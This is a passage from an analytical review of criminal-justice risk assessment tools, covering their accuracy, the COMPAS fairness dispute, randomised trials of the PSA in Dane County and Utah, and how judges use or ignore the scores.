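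The two reviews report similar numbers but describe them differently. Desmarais and her colleagues call the accuracy of pretrial tools acceptable, while Fazel and colleagues call the performance of sentencing tools poor to moderate. Under a convention that Desmarais and Jay Singh set out in 2013, an AUC of 0.64 counts as "good" and 0.71 as "excellent". An evaluator may therefore tell a county official that the local tool is excellent even though it puts almost three in ten pairs of people in the wrong order.

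Violence is the outcome that worries judges most. Sarah Desmarais, John Monahan and James Austin argue in *The Empirical Case for Pretrial Risk Assessment Instruments* (2021) that the tools have good accuracy for violent crime too, much better than chance and in line with what such instruments achieve elsewhere. They are replying to critics who argue that violence before trial is too rare to predict reliably. A 2012 meta-analysis of 68 studies from thirteen countries found a higher average AUC for violent offending (0.72) than for offending in general (0.66).

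The critics still have a point, because the AUC doesn't account for how rare the outcome is. In Florida data that the news organisation ProPublica published in 2016, about 11% of defendants were arrested for a new violent crime within two years. Among those whom COMPAS rated medium or high risk for violence, the figure was 20%. That is nearly twice the average, so the score was informative, but four out of five people rated medium or high risk had no such arrest. A 20% risk may be high enough to justify a reminder call but far too low to justify jailing someone.

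The judge can weigh that only if she has been told the percentage, and usually she hasn't. Most of the studies that Fazel and colleagues reviewed reported the AUC but no measure of calibration. The recent PSA studies in New Mexico and Oregon are better because they give the failure rate at each score.

Outcome rates for each score also show faults that an AUC does not. In New Mexico, people with a court score of 6 missed court barely more often than people with a 5, so the top two scores indicate almost the same risk. A county would have little statistical reason to set stricter supervision for a 6 than for a 5 in its release matrix.

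### Arrests, places and years

Because arrests stand in for offences, a validation study can miss errors that come from the policing itself.

In a hypothetical example, two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 people on release, of whom 300 commit a new offence. Police patrol the first neighbourhood heavily and catch 200 of the 300, but they catch only 100 in the second. The rates of new arrest are 20% and 10%, although people in the two places behave the same way. Developers who fit a formula to these records will find that past arrests predict future ones, partly because the same patrols produced both. Residents of the first neighbourhood will therefore get higher scores. An evaluator who then checks the scores against new arrests will find rates of 20% and 10%, exactly as the formula predicted, and the tool will pass.

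How well arrests measure behaviour depends on the offence. Police have a lot of discretion over whom they search for drugs, and less over a robbery that the victim reports, so arrests for violence are probably a better guide to behaviour than arrests in general. Convictions filter out some mistaken arrests, but they miss more crime and also reflect prosecutors' choices. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi would put more confidence in studies of missed court dates, because a court records an absence regardless of what the police do.

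Results from one place or period may also fail to hold in another. The same review concludes that there is too little evidence to establish which instrument predicts best, or how well any of them would predict outside the setting of a particular study. Rankings seem to hold up better in new places than percentages do. In *Prediction of violent reoffending in people released from prison in England*, Beaudry, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested OxRec, a tool built in Sweden, on 1,770 people and found an AUC of 0.71. The PSA also ranks people sensibly in both New Mexico and Oregon, but the percentages differ, so an Oregon judge who used New Mexico's would be relying on the wrong numbers.

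*Tools for Safe and Smart Bail System Changes* (Petis, 2023) reports that Virginia updated its pretrial tool after a 2009 validation found that some of its factors had no significant predictive value. The state revised the tool again in 2016 because a study had found no significant difference in outcomes between certain risk categories, as with scores of five and six in New Mexico. A 2022 study rated both revisions good to excellent, with the earlier one slightly ahead. The 2016 revision may therefore not have improved the tool, which nobody would have known without testing both. Colorado's tool improved from fair to good in a follow-up study after its 2020 revision.

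Virginia's judges presumably relied on the weak factors for years before 2009. Their trust still does fairly well on the test of whether it would change if the tool were bad, because somebody was checking the tool and the state acted on the results. The same isn't true of a county that adopted its tool in 2015 and hasn't studied it since.

### The dispute over COMPAS

An instrument can be accurate overall and still make different mistakes about different groups. *Machine Bias*, a ProPublica investigation published in May 2016, compared the COMPAS scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their records of new arrests over two years. COMPAS doesn't use race as an input, but the investigation found that among defendants with no new arrest, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a score of medium or high, which ProPublica grouped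 as "higher risk".

Northpointe, as Equivant was then called, replied that July, working from the same counts as ProPublica. It argued that ProPublica had used the wrong measure, because roughly 60% of people with a higher-risk score reoffended in both racial groups.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| *ProPublica's measures* | | |
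| Higher-risk score, among those with no new arrest | 45% | 23% |
| Lower-risk score, among those with a new arrest | 28% | 48% |
| *Northpointe's measure* | | |
| New arrest, among those with a higher-risk score | 63% | 59% |

Later in 2016 and in 2017, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova proved that no tool can satisfy both sides, except in special cases. To see why, suppose that a tool is perfectly calibrated for two groups of 1,000 people. In both groups, 60% of those with a high-risk label reoffend and 20% of those with a low-risk label do. The groups differ only in their base rates, the share of members who reoffend, which are 50% and 30%.

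| | Group A: 500 of 1,000 reoffend | Group B: 300 of 1,000 reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk label | 750 people, of whom 450 reoffend (60%) | 250 people, of whom 150 reoffend (60%) |
| Low-risk label | 250 people, of whom 50 reoffend (20%) | 750 people, of whom 150 reoffend (20%) |
| False positive rate | 300 of 500, or 60% | 100 of 700, or 14% |
| Reoffenders missed | 50 of 500, or 10% | 150 of 300, or 50% |

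A larger share of group A reoffends, so a calibrated tool has to label more of that group high-risk. In both groups, four in ten people with that label won't reoffend. Group A therefore has many more false positives and fewer non-reoffenders, so a larger share of its non-reoffenders are wrongly labeled high-risk.

The county could try to fix this by relabeling about 570 of group A's 750 high-risk people as low risk, which would bring the group's false positive rate down to 14%. It can't pick out the people who won't reoffend, because the tool would already have labeled them low risk if that were possible, so 60% of those it relabels will reoffend. The low-risk label in group A would then cover 820 people, of whom 392, or 48%, reoffend, compared with 20% of those labeled low risk in group B. A judge who read the label the same way for both groups would be badly misinformed about one of them.

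Chouldechova's version puts the relationship into a formula. Let *p* be a group's base rate, *v* the share of high-risk labels that turn out right, and *m* the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then:

False positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*)

For Black defendants in Broward County this gives 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72, or 45%, and for white defendants 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52, or 23%, which are ProPublica's figures. If *v* and *m* are the same for two groups, their false positive rates can match only if *p* is also the same or the tool never makes a mistake.

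So neither party had its arithmetic wrong, and no improvement to the software would have resolved their disagreement about which inequality is worse. A judge who uses the score to assess the person in front of her needs Northpointe's kind of equality. A Black defendant who was never going to reoffend has more reason to care about ProPublica's, since his chance of a damaging score was 45%, compared with 23% for a similar white defendant. Kleinberg and Chouldechova's proofs don't establish which kind of equality should be given up.

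Northpointe's defence also depends on how well arrests measure crime. If police in Broward County arrested Black residents more readily for the same conduct, part of the gap between the 51% and 39% rearrest rates reflects policing, and so do the scores of a tool that matches those rates. A Black and a white defendant with the same score could then be equally likely to be rearrested, even though the Black defendant was less likely to have committed a new crime. The Broward data can't show how large this effect was.

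ProPublica's data had another fault, which was not found for three years. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had wrongly kept some people with new arrests in its two-year sample. Correcting the mistake lowered the overall rate of new arrest from 45.1% to 36.2%. The false positive rates barely changed, so ProPublica's main finding still holds, but the share of higher-risk people who reoffended was lower than either side had believed. By then many researchers had used the data to test their own ideas about fairness.

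The COMPAS evidence covers one tool in one county, but Desmarais and her colleagues looked across 11 studies of pretrial tools. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they found that predictive validity was broadly similar between racial and ethnic groups, although three studies found it lower for defendants of colour. This is reassuring about whether a score means the same thing for everyone, but it provides little evidence about false positive rates, which the validation studies seldom report.

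Leaving a characteristic out of the formula doesn't guarantee equal treatment. Black defendants in American data are younger on average than white defendants, so they more often receive points for youth. Leaving out sex can itself cause error, because women reoffend less than men with similar records, and a formula that ignores this will tend to overstate women's risk.

Unequal error rates don't necessarily make decisions more unequal, because judges' decisions already showed disparities before the tools were introduced. In *Disparate impact of risk assessment instruments*, Lawson, Narkewicz and Vincent (2024) reviewed 21 articles on 13 instruments and found no strong evidence that the tools had widened racial gaps in legal outcomes. Few high-quality studies were available, which weakens the finding.

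### Do the scores beat unaided judges?

A score that is wrong about many people may still deserve reliance if the alternative is wrong about more. Whoever decides whether the 22-year-old goes home tonight will make a forecast even without a score.

Julia Dressel and Hany Farid's *The accuracy, fairness, and limits of predicting recidivism* (2018) found that COMPAS predicted reoffending about as accurately as people recruited online with no legal training required. The study used short descriptions of 1,000 defendants from the Broward data, giving each person's age, sex, current charge and criminal record. Each of the 400 participants predicted whether 50 of these defendants would reoffend within two years. The average participant was right about 62% of the time, and the majority view of the 20 people who judged each defendant was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65% of the time. A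 formula using only age and number of past convictions did as well as COMPAS or the majority view.

The result for the two-factor formula is hard to explain away, and it was embarrassing for the makers of COMPAS, whose questionnaire has more than a hundred items. The result for the human participants is easier to explain away, because they learned after every answer whether they had been right and could adjust as they went along. Judges don't get that kind of feedback. Zhiyuan Lin, Jongbin Jung, Sharad Goel and Jennifer Skeem repeated the experiment in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism* (2020). With feedback, they got nearly the same result as Dressel and Farid. They then removed the feedback, tried other datasets and gave some participants a fuller list of risk factors. The algorithms were more accurate than the participants in all three additional datasets. The gaps were widest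 without feedback. In one such test, on violent reoffending, the participants were right about 60% of the time and the algorithm close to 90%.

That last figure overstates the algorithm's skill, because so few people in the Florida records had a new arrest for violence that never predicting one would have been about as accurate. The test does show that people badly overestimate violence when nobody corrects them. A judge who sees frightening charges all day and rarely learns what happened to the people she released is in much the same position.

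Even so, the participants had an easier task than a judge, because they saw only relevant facts, in the same order for each case. Judges also see police reports, victims' statements and the defendant's manner in court, some of which helps and some of which misleads. Researchers have to use real decisions to find out how real judges compare, and this raises two problems.

It would be unfair to score a decision to detain as a forecast, because a judge may send someone to prison for the seriousness of the crime while thinking him unlikely to repeat it. Economists call this the omitted payoff problem.

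The other problem, known as selective labels, is harder to get around. Researchers can see what people did only if a judge released them. Suppose two men have identical records and the same score. The judge hears that one has threatened a witness, so she jails him and releases the other, who behaves perfectly. A researcher who has only the records might assume that the jailed man would have behaved perfectly too, and conclude that the judge jailed him for nothing. But the threat, which the records don't show, may have justified jailing him. Filling in the missing outcomes from the outcomes of similar people who were released therefore tends to make judges look worse than they are. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac had to do this when they simulated the effects of Virginia's sentencing tool in 2024, and they present the result as tentative.

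Selective labels also distort ordinary validation studies. For example, if judges released only the people with a score of 6 who seemed less risky, the observed failure rate would be lower than the rate for everyone with that score.

Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) partly got round both problems in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, using several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013. New York law required judges to consider only whether a defendant was likely to return to court, so a detention decision was closer to a prediction than a sentencing decision is. The courts also assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so lenient and strict judges saw much the same mix of defendants.

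An invented example shows why that helps. A lenient judge releases 90 of every 100 defendants, and 18 of them miss court. A strict judge releases 80, and 14 miss court. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90 and remove the ten that the algorithm scores as riskiest. The lenient judge released all of the remaining 80, so the researchers know whether each one missed court and don't have to guess what a jailed defendant would have done. If six of the ten removed had missed court, then 12 of the remaining 80 did, two fewer than under the strict judge.

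The method provides no evidence about the ten people whom even the lenient judge jailed. For them, Kleinberg and colleagues ran the simulation under a range of assumptions about what the judges might have known.

They estimated that following the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% with no more people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more crime. These are alternatives, and a city can't have both in full. "Crime" in the first figure mostly means missed court dates, too, so it would be a mistake to read it as a quarter fewer robberies. (The researchers report that the algorithm could achieve such gains while also reducing racial disparities.)

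Much of the gain came from the riskiest defendants. Judges released nearly half of the people whom the algorithm put in the top 1% for risk, and more than half of those released then missed court. The judges seemed to pay too much attention to the current charge. They were lenient with high-risk people who faced a minor charge and harsh with low-risk people who faced a serious one. Strict judges drew their extra detentions from every level of predicted risk, instead of jailing the next most dangerous people. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better at reducing crime than the judges did. The most likely explanation is that it copied their general habits but not their inconsistency in deciding similar cases from one day to the next.

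Ashesh Rambachan reanalyzed the New York data in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data* (2024), with fewer assumptions about what the judges wanted. He looked for decisions that no consistent policy could explain. Suppose a judge releases defendants with one profile, and half of them miss court. The same judge jails defendants with another profile, of whom at most 40% would have missed court even under the most pessimistic assumption about the missing outcomes. Neither strictness nor leniency can explain this pattern, so the judge must be misjudging the risk of at least one group. Rambachan estimates that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes of this kind. The true share could be higher because the estimate excludes judges whose errors could be explained by unusual preferences.

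He also found that replacing judges with an algorithm only in the types of case where they made systematic mistakes led to better results than leaving every decision to judges. Whether replacing them in every case was also an improvement depends on how one weighs unnecessary detention against missed hearings. This gives some support to using scores selectively, and rather less to a rule that judges should always follow them.

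These results are also weak evidence about the tools that most courts own. Kleinberg and colleagues built their algorithm from New York's own records, with a machine-learning method that combines a long series of decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The PSA, by contrast, uses the same weights in Arizona as in Utah. In a 2025 analysis of the first randomised trial of such a tool, the PSA's recommendations misclassified more people than judges working alone did, and had a higher rate of false positives. The New York studies make a good case that judges' decisions could be improved, but each county would have to find out for itself whether its own instrument improves them.

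### Michigan's 30%

Michigan's prison service is due to start piloting a new system for assigning prisoners to security levels on 1 December 2026. Mathews (2026), in *New Prisoner Classification System Announced By MDOC*, reported for a local radio station that officials expect it to improve their ability to predict future violence by "approximately 30%". The department's announcement, as reproduced below the report, doesn't include that figure or anything that would explain it. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, also found no account of how the department had arrived at the figure, and asked for comment.

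The announcement cites rising violence in prisons as a reason for the change. Assaults on prison staff across the United States rose by 77% between 2019 and 2024, and assaults between prisoners by 54%. The department brought in Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation that works with agencies in 19 states, to help develop a system that can use current data instead of waiting for scheduled reviews. Michigan holds about 32,000 people, mostly at four security levels (I, II, IV and V). Prisoners at higher levels have less freedom to move around and may lose access to vocational training or higher education. The department's director, Heidi Washington, calls the tool "dynamic" and "objective". The announcement doesn't call it AI, although Recidiviz uses that word for its wider platform.

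The claim of 30% greater accuracy could mean several things, but it can't be true if it means that the system is right 30% more often than someone who predicts that no prisoner will assault anyone. CBS News reported in March 2026 that Michigan had recorded 355 assaults on prison employees and 527 on prisoners in the previous year. Even if a different person had committed each of these 882 assaults, fewer than 3% of prisoners would have committed one, so predicting no assaults would be right about 97% of the time.

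The department may mean that the AUC rose by 30%, for example from 0.60 to 0.78. That would be higher than the AUC in every large independent study in Fazel and colleagues' review of sentencing tools, though prison violence is a different outcome. Or it may mean that the new system identifies 130 future attackers where the old one identified 100. That would be useful, but the state could get the same result without better prediction by putting more people in high security.

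The baseline for the new system's 30% improvement is also unclear. Under the Michigan Administrative Code, a committee appointed by the warden sets most security levels. It must choose the least restrictive level that meets a list of needs, including preventing escape and providing medical care. A committee might therefore place a frail man near a clinic because of his medical needs, even if it rates his risk of violence as low. If the baseline is past placements, the comparison would treat such decisions as predictions of violence and make the committees look worse at forecasting than they are, which is the omitted payoff problem again.

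The selective labels problem has a counterpart here. Suppose the tool rates a man as dangerous, the prison moves him to Level V, and he then attacks nobody. Either the tool was wrong about him or the stricter regime prevented an attack, and his record looks the same in both cases. Closer supervision may also lead officers to write up more misconduct, and a system that uses current data could treat those reports as further signs of danger.

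The department says that it will use the pilot to see how well the tool performs before considering wider use. That is the right order in which to do things. To support the 30% claim, it would need to publish at least the following:

- The measure behind the figure, with the old system's result and the new one's on the same prisoners. These should be prisoners whose records the developers didn't use to build the tool.
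- What counts as violence. A punch that an officer writes up and an assault that puts someone in hospital are very different outcomes, and the first depends much more on who was watching.
- The rate of violence at each score, and how many people the tool would move to a higher level who then harm nobody.
- The same results by race and age. Because the pilot covers only men's prisons, it can't justify using the tool for women.
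- A comparison with similar prisons that keep the old system, ideally with the pilot sites chosen by lot. Assaults on staff in Michigan rose from 299 to 355 in a single year with no new tool, so a fall of the same size at the pilot sites wouldn't prove much.
- How often staff depart from the tool's classification, and what happens when they do.
- An evaluation by someone other than the department and Recidiviz, given how much better tools tend to look when their developers help to write the study.

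## How far do judges, prosecutors and officials follow the scores?

A county that has tested its instrument still doesn't know whether the scores change judges' decisions, because judges may read the report and decide as they would have anyway. The county can count how often decisions match the recommendation, but that count is easy to misread.

Measuring a score's influence on a judge requires knowing what she would have decided without it. Suppose a judge's decisions match the recommendation in 70 of 100 cases. She also has the defendant's criminal record, which is where most of the PSA's nine factors come from, so she would probably release most people with short records and set bail for many with long ones whatever the recommendation was. If she would have agreed in 70 cases without seeing the score, it may have had no influence on her. If she would have agreed in only 40, it changed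 at least 30 decisions.

### The Dane County trial

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers led by Harvard's Access to Justice Lab ran the first randomised trial of a risk score in real court decisions, described in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020). From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, a court employee numbered the cases in the order they arrived, and clerks calculated the PSA for each one. The judge received a printout with the scores, the criminal history behind them and a recommendation only if the case number was even. In every case the judge had the arresting officer's sworn account. Sometimes the defence lawyer described the person's job and family, and the prosecutor added details about the arrest.

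The recommendation came from the county's own grid, and the researchers reduced it to two options. One was a signature bond, where the person signs a promise to return and pays nothing, and the other was cash bail, where the person has to deposit money with the court to get out.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) covers decisions in 1,891 first arrests. The judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation 69.9% of the time without the printout and 75.5% of the time with it. The difference of 5.6 percentage points is the best estimate of the PSA's net influence, with a margin of error of about four points either way.

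In Ben-Michael and colleagues' table, the judge's decision matched the PSA's recommendation in 70% of the cases where the judge never saw it. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi mistakenly give this figure as the rate at which judges who received the PSA followed it. Much of the agreement is coincidence. The judge gave signature bonds in about 75% of those cases and the PSA recommended them in about 64%, so a judge who gave the same number of signature bonds at random would have matched the PSA 57% of the time.

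The same table shows where the printout made a difference.

| | Without the PSA | With the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended cash bail | 43% (149 of 344) | 52% (173 of 335) |
| Cash bail when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 15% (89 of 599) | 11% (70 of 613) |
| Cash bail in all cases | 25% (238 of 943) | 26% (243 of 948) |

The judge became stricter when the PSA recommended cash bail and slightly more lenient when it didn't. The two shifts cancelled out, so the bottom row alone doesn't show that the PSA had an effect. Still, when the judge could see a recommendation of cash bail, he or she gave almost half of the defendants a signature bond.

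#### Did the decisions improve?

The judge can err by giving a signature bond to someone who then commits an offence, or by demanding cash from someone who would have behaved without it. The selective labels problem hides the second error, because no one can observe how that person would have behaved on a signature bond.

Randomisation lets researchers compare the number of unnecessary bail orders in the two groups, even though they can't see how people given cash bail would have behaved on a signature bond. Cases got odd or even numbers by chance, so both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave on a signature bond. Each of these people either gets a signature bond and is seen to behave, or has to pay cash bail unnecessarily. So if one group has more signature bonds that turn out well, it must have fewer unnecessary bail orders, by the same amount.

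The counts that Imai and colleagues published allow a rough version of this calculation for new arrests.

| | Without the PSA (943 cases) | With the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Signature bond, no new arrest | 494 (52.4%) | 503 (53.1%) |
| Signature bond, new arrest | 211 (22.4%) | 202 (21.3%) |

With the PSA, there were about 0.7 fewer unnecessary bail orders per 100 cases and 1.1 fewer signature bonds that ended in a new arrest, or roughly 1.7 fewer errors in all. But in groups of this size, chance alone could easily produce a gap of seven errors per 100 in either direction.

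Ben-Michael and colleagues used a more refined method on slightly updated data. They found no significant change in errors for missed court dates, new arrests or violent arrests, either overall or among men, women, white and non-white defendants separately. They call their estimates relatively precise, but the rough margin above suggests more caution, since the study could have missed a modest improvement or deterioration.

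They also estimated what would have happened if the PSA's recommendations had replaced the judge. The PSA recommended cash bail in 36% of cases, while the judge imposed it in 25%, and the extra bail orders would have fallen largely on people who didn't need them. Whether that is worse overall depends on how one weighs the two errors. For violent arrests, the judge alone did better for anyone who thinks an unnecessary bail order is at least about a third as bad as a violent arrest after a signature bond. For missed court dates, the unnecessary order has to be at least 1.6 times as bad as the missed date. Below those values the data don't favour either. (Llama 3, an open-source language model from 2024, was also harsher than the judge when the researchers gave it the same facts.)

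The PSA doesn't use a defendant's sex, but the judge may have used the PSA differently for men and women. Women received signature bonds in 79% of cases without the printout and 84% with it, while men received them in 74% of cases without it and 72% with it. Imai and colleagues rightly call this evidence suggestive, since only 400 of the defendants were women.

#### One judge, and only half the cases

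Raji and Liu (2025) state in *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* that only one judge took part in the trial, which fits the trial papers' usual references to "the judge". In effect, the trial is a careful study of one person, with 1,891 observations. The margins of error above account for chance in which cases arrived, but not for differences between judges. Another judge might have followed every recommendation or ignored them all.

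The figures are also interim, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. The researchers delivered a final report, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), to the county in January 2024. Ben-Michael and colleagues present their numbers to illustrate a method, not as the trial's final results.

Raji and Liu also object that the standard analysis assumes showing a judge a score in one case doesn't affect how she handles another. This objection would apply even to a trial with fifty judges. People like to be consistent, so a judge who sees scores in only half of her cases may settle on a routine that works without them and follow it even when she has a score.

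In the simplest version of their model, a judge ignores every score until the share of her cases that come with one passes some threshold, and then follows them all. Suppose the threshold is 60%. A trial that shows her scores in half of her cases would find that they have no influence on her decisions. If the county then gave her a score in every case, she would follow all of them, so the trial's result would be wrong for the policy it was meant to test.

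The Dane County judge responded slightly to the PSA, so this all-or-nothing version can't be right there, though a gradual one might be. Raji and Liu also model judges who respond less as they see more high-risk scores, because they can act on only so many, and judges who respond less after seeing the tool make mistakes. These are models and simulations built on the Dane County data, and nobody has yet observed a judge crossing such a threshold. Researchers could look for one in a trial that gives some judges scores in a quarter of their cases and others in three quarters.

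According to a county memo, *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), Dane County began printing the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody on 3 January 2020. Comparing the judge's agreement with the PSA before and after that date would have been an informative, though unplanned, test, but the pandemic disrupted the courts within three months.

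### The same nudge in Utah

Some of the same researchers ran a second trial in four Utah counties, and *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports on 9,855 first arrests from it. Judges made the initial decision online from written files, without a hearing, so they did not hear from the defendant or any lawyer. They had the charges, the officer's statement, any criminal history they chose to look up and, for a random half of defendants, the PSA.

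In Utah, judges were harsher than the PSA. When they couldn't see its recommendations, they released only 18% of people without requiring cash bail, although the PSA would have recommended this for 66%. Their decisions matched the recommendations in about 42% of cases when they couldn't see them and 48% when they could.

| | Agreement without the PSA | Agreement with the PSA | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
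| Dane County | 70% | 76% | 6 points |
| Utah | 42% | 48% | 6 points |

Seeing the PSA's recommendation shifted agreement with it by about the same amount in Dane County and Utah. The Dane County judge agreed with the PSA far more often than the Utah judges did, but that alone doesn't show that the judge trusted it more. In Utah, the shift was mostly toward leniency, because the PSA's recommendations were usually more lenient than the judges' decisions. The share of people released without cash bail rose from 18% to 24%, too large a change to attribute to chance in a trial of this size.

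Calling the PSA itself harsh or lenient makes little sense, because each place writes its own grid and judges start from different habits. The PSA would help a county release more people if its judges resembled Utah's, but might not if they resembled Dane County's.

A laboratory experiment by Nina Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2019) produced a similar figure. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases after seeing an algorithm's advice. The similarity may be a coincidence, because the participants weren't judges and their predictions didn't affect anyone's liberty.

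### What happens over several years?

Research trials show what judges do when they are being studied. Kentucky and Virginia have used scores for much longer. In a policy brief that uses the two states as case studies, Stevenson and Doleac (2018) argue that the effects of these tools depend crucially on how judges use them.

In 2011 Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory in bail decisions. The new law required judges to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without money bail unless they gave a reason not to. Megan Stevenson examined more than a million cases for *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). She found that judges changed their bail orders considerably at first, but the share of defendants released before trial rose only slightly. Some of the defendants now released without money bail would presumably have paid it before. Missed court dates and new arrests also increased.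 Over the next few years, judges gradually returned to their old habits.

Kentucky's law required judges to consider a score and also attached a recommendation to it. In later work, the economist Alex Albright tried to isolate the effect of the recommendation, and found that a recommendation of leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases. Her explanation is that the recommendation gives judges some protection from blame if the person goes on to commit a crime. If so, an official can follow a score without believing that it is accurate.

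In 2003, Virginia introduced a sentencing tool to identify low-risk people convicted of non-violent felonies, such as theft and drug offences, whom judges might keep out of prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentences in response to it. Their 2019 working paper reported longer sentences for people with high scores and shorter ones for people with low scores, but no detectable benefit to public safety and no fall in incarceration. It also reported that judges seemed to use the scores less over time.

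The judges consistently gave young people lighter sentences than the scores implied. Stevenson and Doleac don't attribute this to bad forecasting. A judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to steal again and still think he deserves another chance.

Some departures from the tool's advice may reflect judges' bias. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's summary of the study, Black defendants tended to get longer sentences than the advice implied.

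In Virginia, the scores' influence faded even though judges saw them routinely. This also complicates Raji and Liu's argument, which implies that greater exposure should have strengthened that influence. The decline could still fit the version of their argument in which judges lose trust as they see the tool make mistakes, but judges would also have relied on the scores less if they had decided that the scores served a purpose they didn't share.

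Parole boards may respond differently. Pennsylvania's board received forecasts from the machine-learning tool mentioned earlier, and Richard Berk studied the effects in 2017. The overall release rate didn't change, but the board apparently released a different mix of prisoners, and fewer of them were arrested again. As in Dane County, decisions changed in both directions and cancelled out in the total. The result is encouraging, although Berk was evaluating a tool he had designed.

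### The same score for a rich and a poor defendant

A score can also influence judges differently depending on whom it describes. Jennifer Skeem, Nicholas Scurich and John Monahan tested this in *Impact of Risk Assessment on Judges' Fairness in Sentencing Relatively Poor Defendants* (2020) by asking 340 judges with sentencing experience to sentence a defendant in a written case. The cases were identical except for whether the defendant was relatively poor or relatively affluent and whether the file included risk assessment information.

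| | Chance of incarceration without risk information | With risk information |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively poor defendant | about 46% | about 61% |
| Relatively affluent defendant | about 60% | about 44% |

The same information made judges harsher to the poor defendant and more lenient to the affluent one. Its average effect across the two was close to zero, so a study that ignored wealth would have reported that judges disregarded the information.

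One plausible explanation is that the risk information shifted judges' attention from blame to risk. Unemployment and poor schooling can count in a defendant's favour when a judge is thinking about blame, but they look like signs of future offending when she is thinking about risk. If that is right, the information changed how judges read the rest of the file, and removing poverty from the formula wouldn't prevent that.

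The judges read a short invented case, and their decisions sent nobody to prison. The effect might be weaker in a real courtroom, where judges have much more to notice. But the experiment does show that a judge can treat two people differently even when the formula gives them the same score.

### Why judges ignore them

By judges' own accounts, distrust of algorithms only partly explains why they don't always follow risk scores. In a survey of Virginia's judges that John Monahan, Anne Metz and Brandon Garrett published in 2018, a strong majority agreed that sentencing should take the risk of reoffending into account. A strong majority also said that their area lacked adequate alternatives to prison. A judge can fully believe a low score and still find no treatment programme with a free place for the person. Most of the judges also opposed a rule that would require them to give written reasons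 for not using an alternative for a low-risk person.

In *Judging Risk* (2020), Garrett and Monahan examine why officials so often fail to use risk information consistently. They attribute this largely to how jurisdictions introduce the tools. If a state gives judges scores but little training, few treatment places and no guidance on using the scores, each judge has to decide how to use them, and some won't use them at all.

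Pennsylvania is a more extreme case. Its sentencing commission spent years developing a tool, against strong public opposition, and introduced it in 2020. Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other court officials for *Ghosting the Machine* (2023) and found that judges overwhelmingly ignored it. Some called it useless or a waste of time. To satisfy critics, the commission had weakened the tool until it only suggested that judges get more information about people with unusually high or low risk, usually through a pre-sentence report on the person's background. Some counties already ordered these reports almost routinely, and others rarely did, so the suggestion made little difference in either. The commission had also communicated so poorly with judges that some knew very little about the tool. Pruss argues that these problems, rather than fear or dislike of machines, explain why judges ignored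 it.

Interviews about the PSA give a milder picture. *The Intuitive-Override Model* (Matthew DeMichele and colleagues, 2021) describes judges who accept the scores as useful background but start with their own impression of the case. They are reassured when the score fits that impression and tend to follow the impression when it doesn't. Such judges would often agree with the scores even though the scores changed few of their decisions, which is roughly the pattern in Dane County.

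People don't always know why they decide as they do, and judges have good reason to tell an interviewer that they think for themselves. These interview studies are therefore better evidence about practical obstacles, such as the lack of treatment places, than about how much scores influence people who deny being influenced.

Joel Miller and Carrie Maloney surveyed probation and parole staff in 2013 and found that some filled in the required assessment forms but then made their decisions without using them. Counting completed forms would therefore not show how often staff use the assessments.

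### Prosecutors and plea bargains

Researchers know much less about prosecutors than about judges, although prosecutors may matter more. Most American convictions come from guilty pleas, and the prosecution and defense have often agreed on the charge, and sometimes the sentence, before a judge looks at a score. Virginia law allows the prosecutor's office to complete the sentencing worksheets if the court and the defendant agree, so the prosecutor may know the score before the judge does. A high score could make a prosecutor less willing to offer probation, but plea negotiations leave few records, so it is hard to find out whether this happens.

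Ebbe Ebbesen and Vladimir Konecni studied bail hearings in 1975. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the judges said they weighed many factors but seemed to rely almost exclusively on the prosecutor's recommendation. If any judges still do this, a score could influence their decisions through the prosecutor even if they never read it. Neither PSA trial could detect such an effect, because both varied only what the judge received, and in Utah no prosecutor took part in the decision.

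A score that sways a judge towards detention can also affect the defendant's plea, even if nobody mentions the score in the negotiations. In a study of Philadelphia and Miami, Will Dobbie, Jacob Goldin and Crystal Yang (2018) found that people held before trial were more likely to be convicted, mainly because more of them pleaded guilty. Someone in jail may take a deal that gets him out sooner, even if he has a decent defence.

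ProPublica's 2016 investigation of COMPAS described the case of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools in Wisconsin. The prosecutor and the defence had agreed on a year in the county jail. The judge saw that COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence, rejected the deal and sentenced him to two years in state prison. At a later hearing the judge said that without COMPAS he would probably have given a year and a half, and he reduced the sentence to that. Judges very rarely state so exactly how a score affected their decision, but a single case can't show how often such things happen.

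### Are judges relying on the scores too much?

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the available evidence doesn't suggest over-reliance on risk scores. In their reading, the scores have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, and the scores' fading influence in Virginia should ease fears of automation bias.

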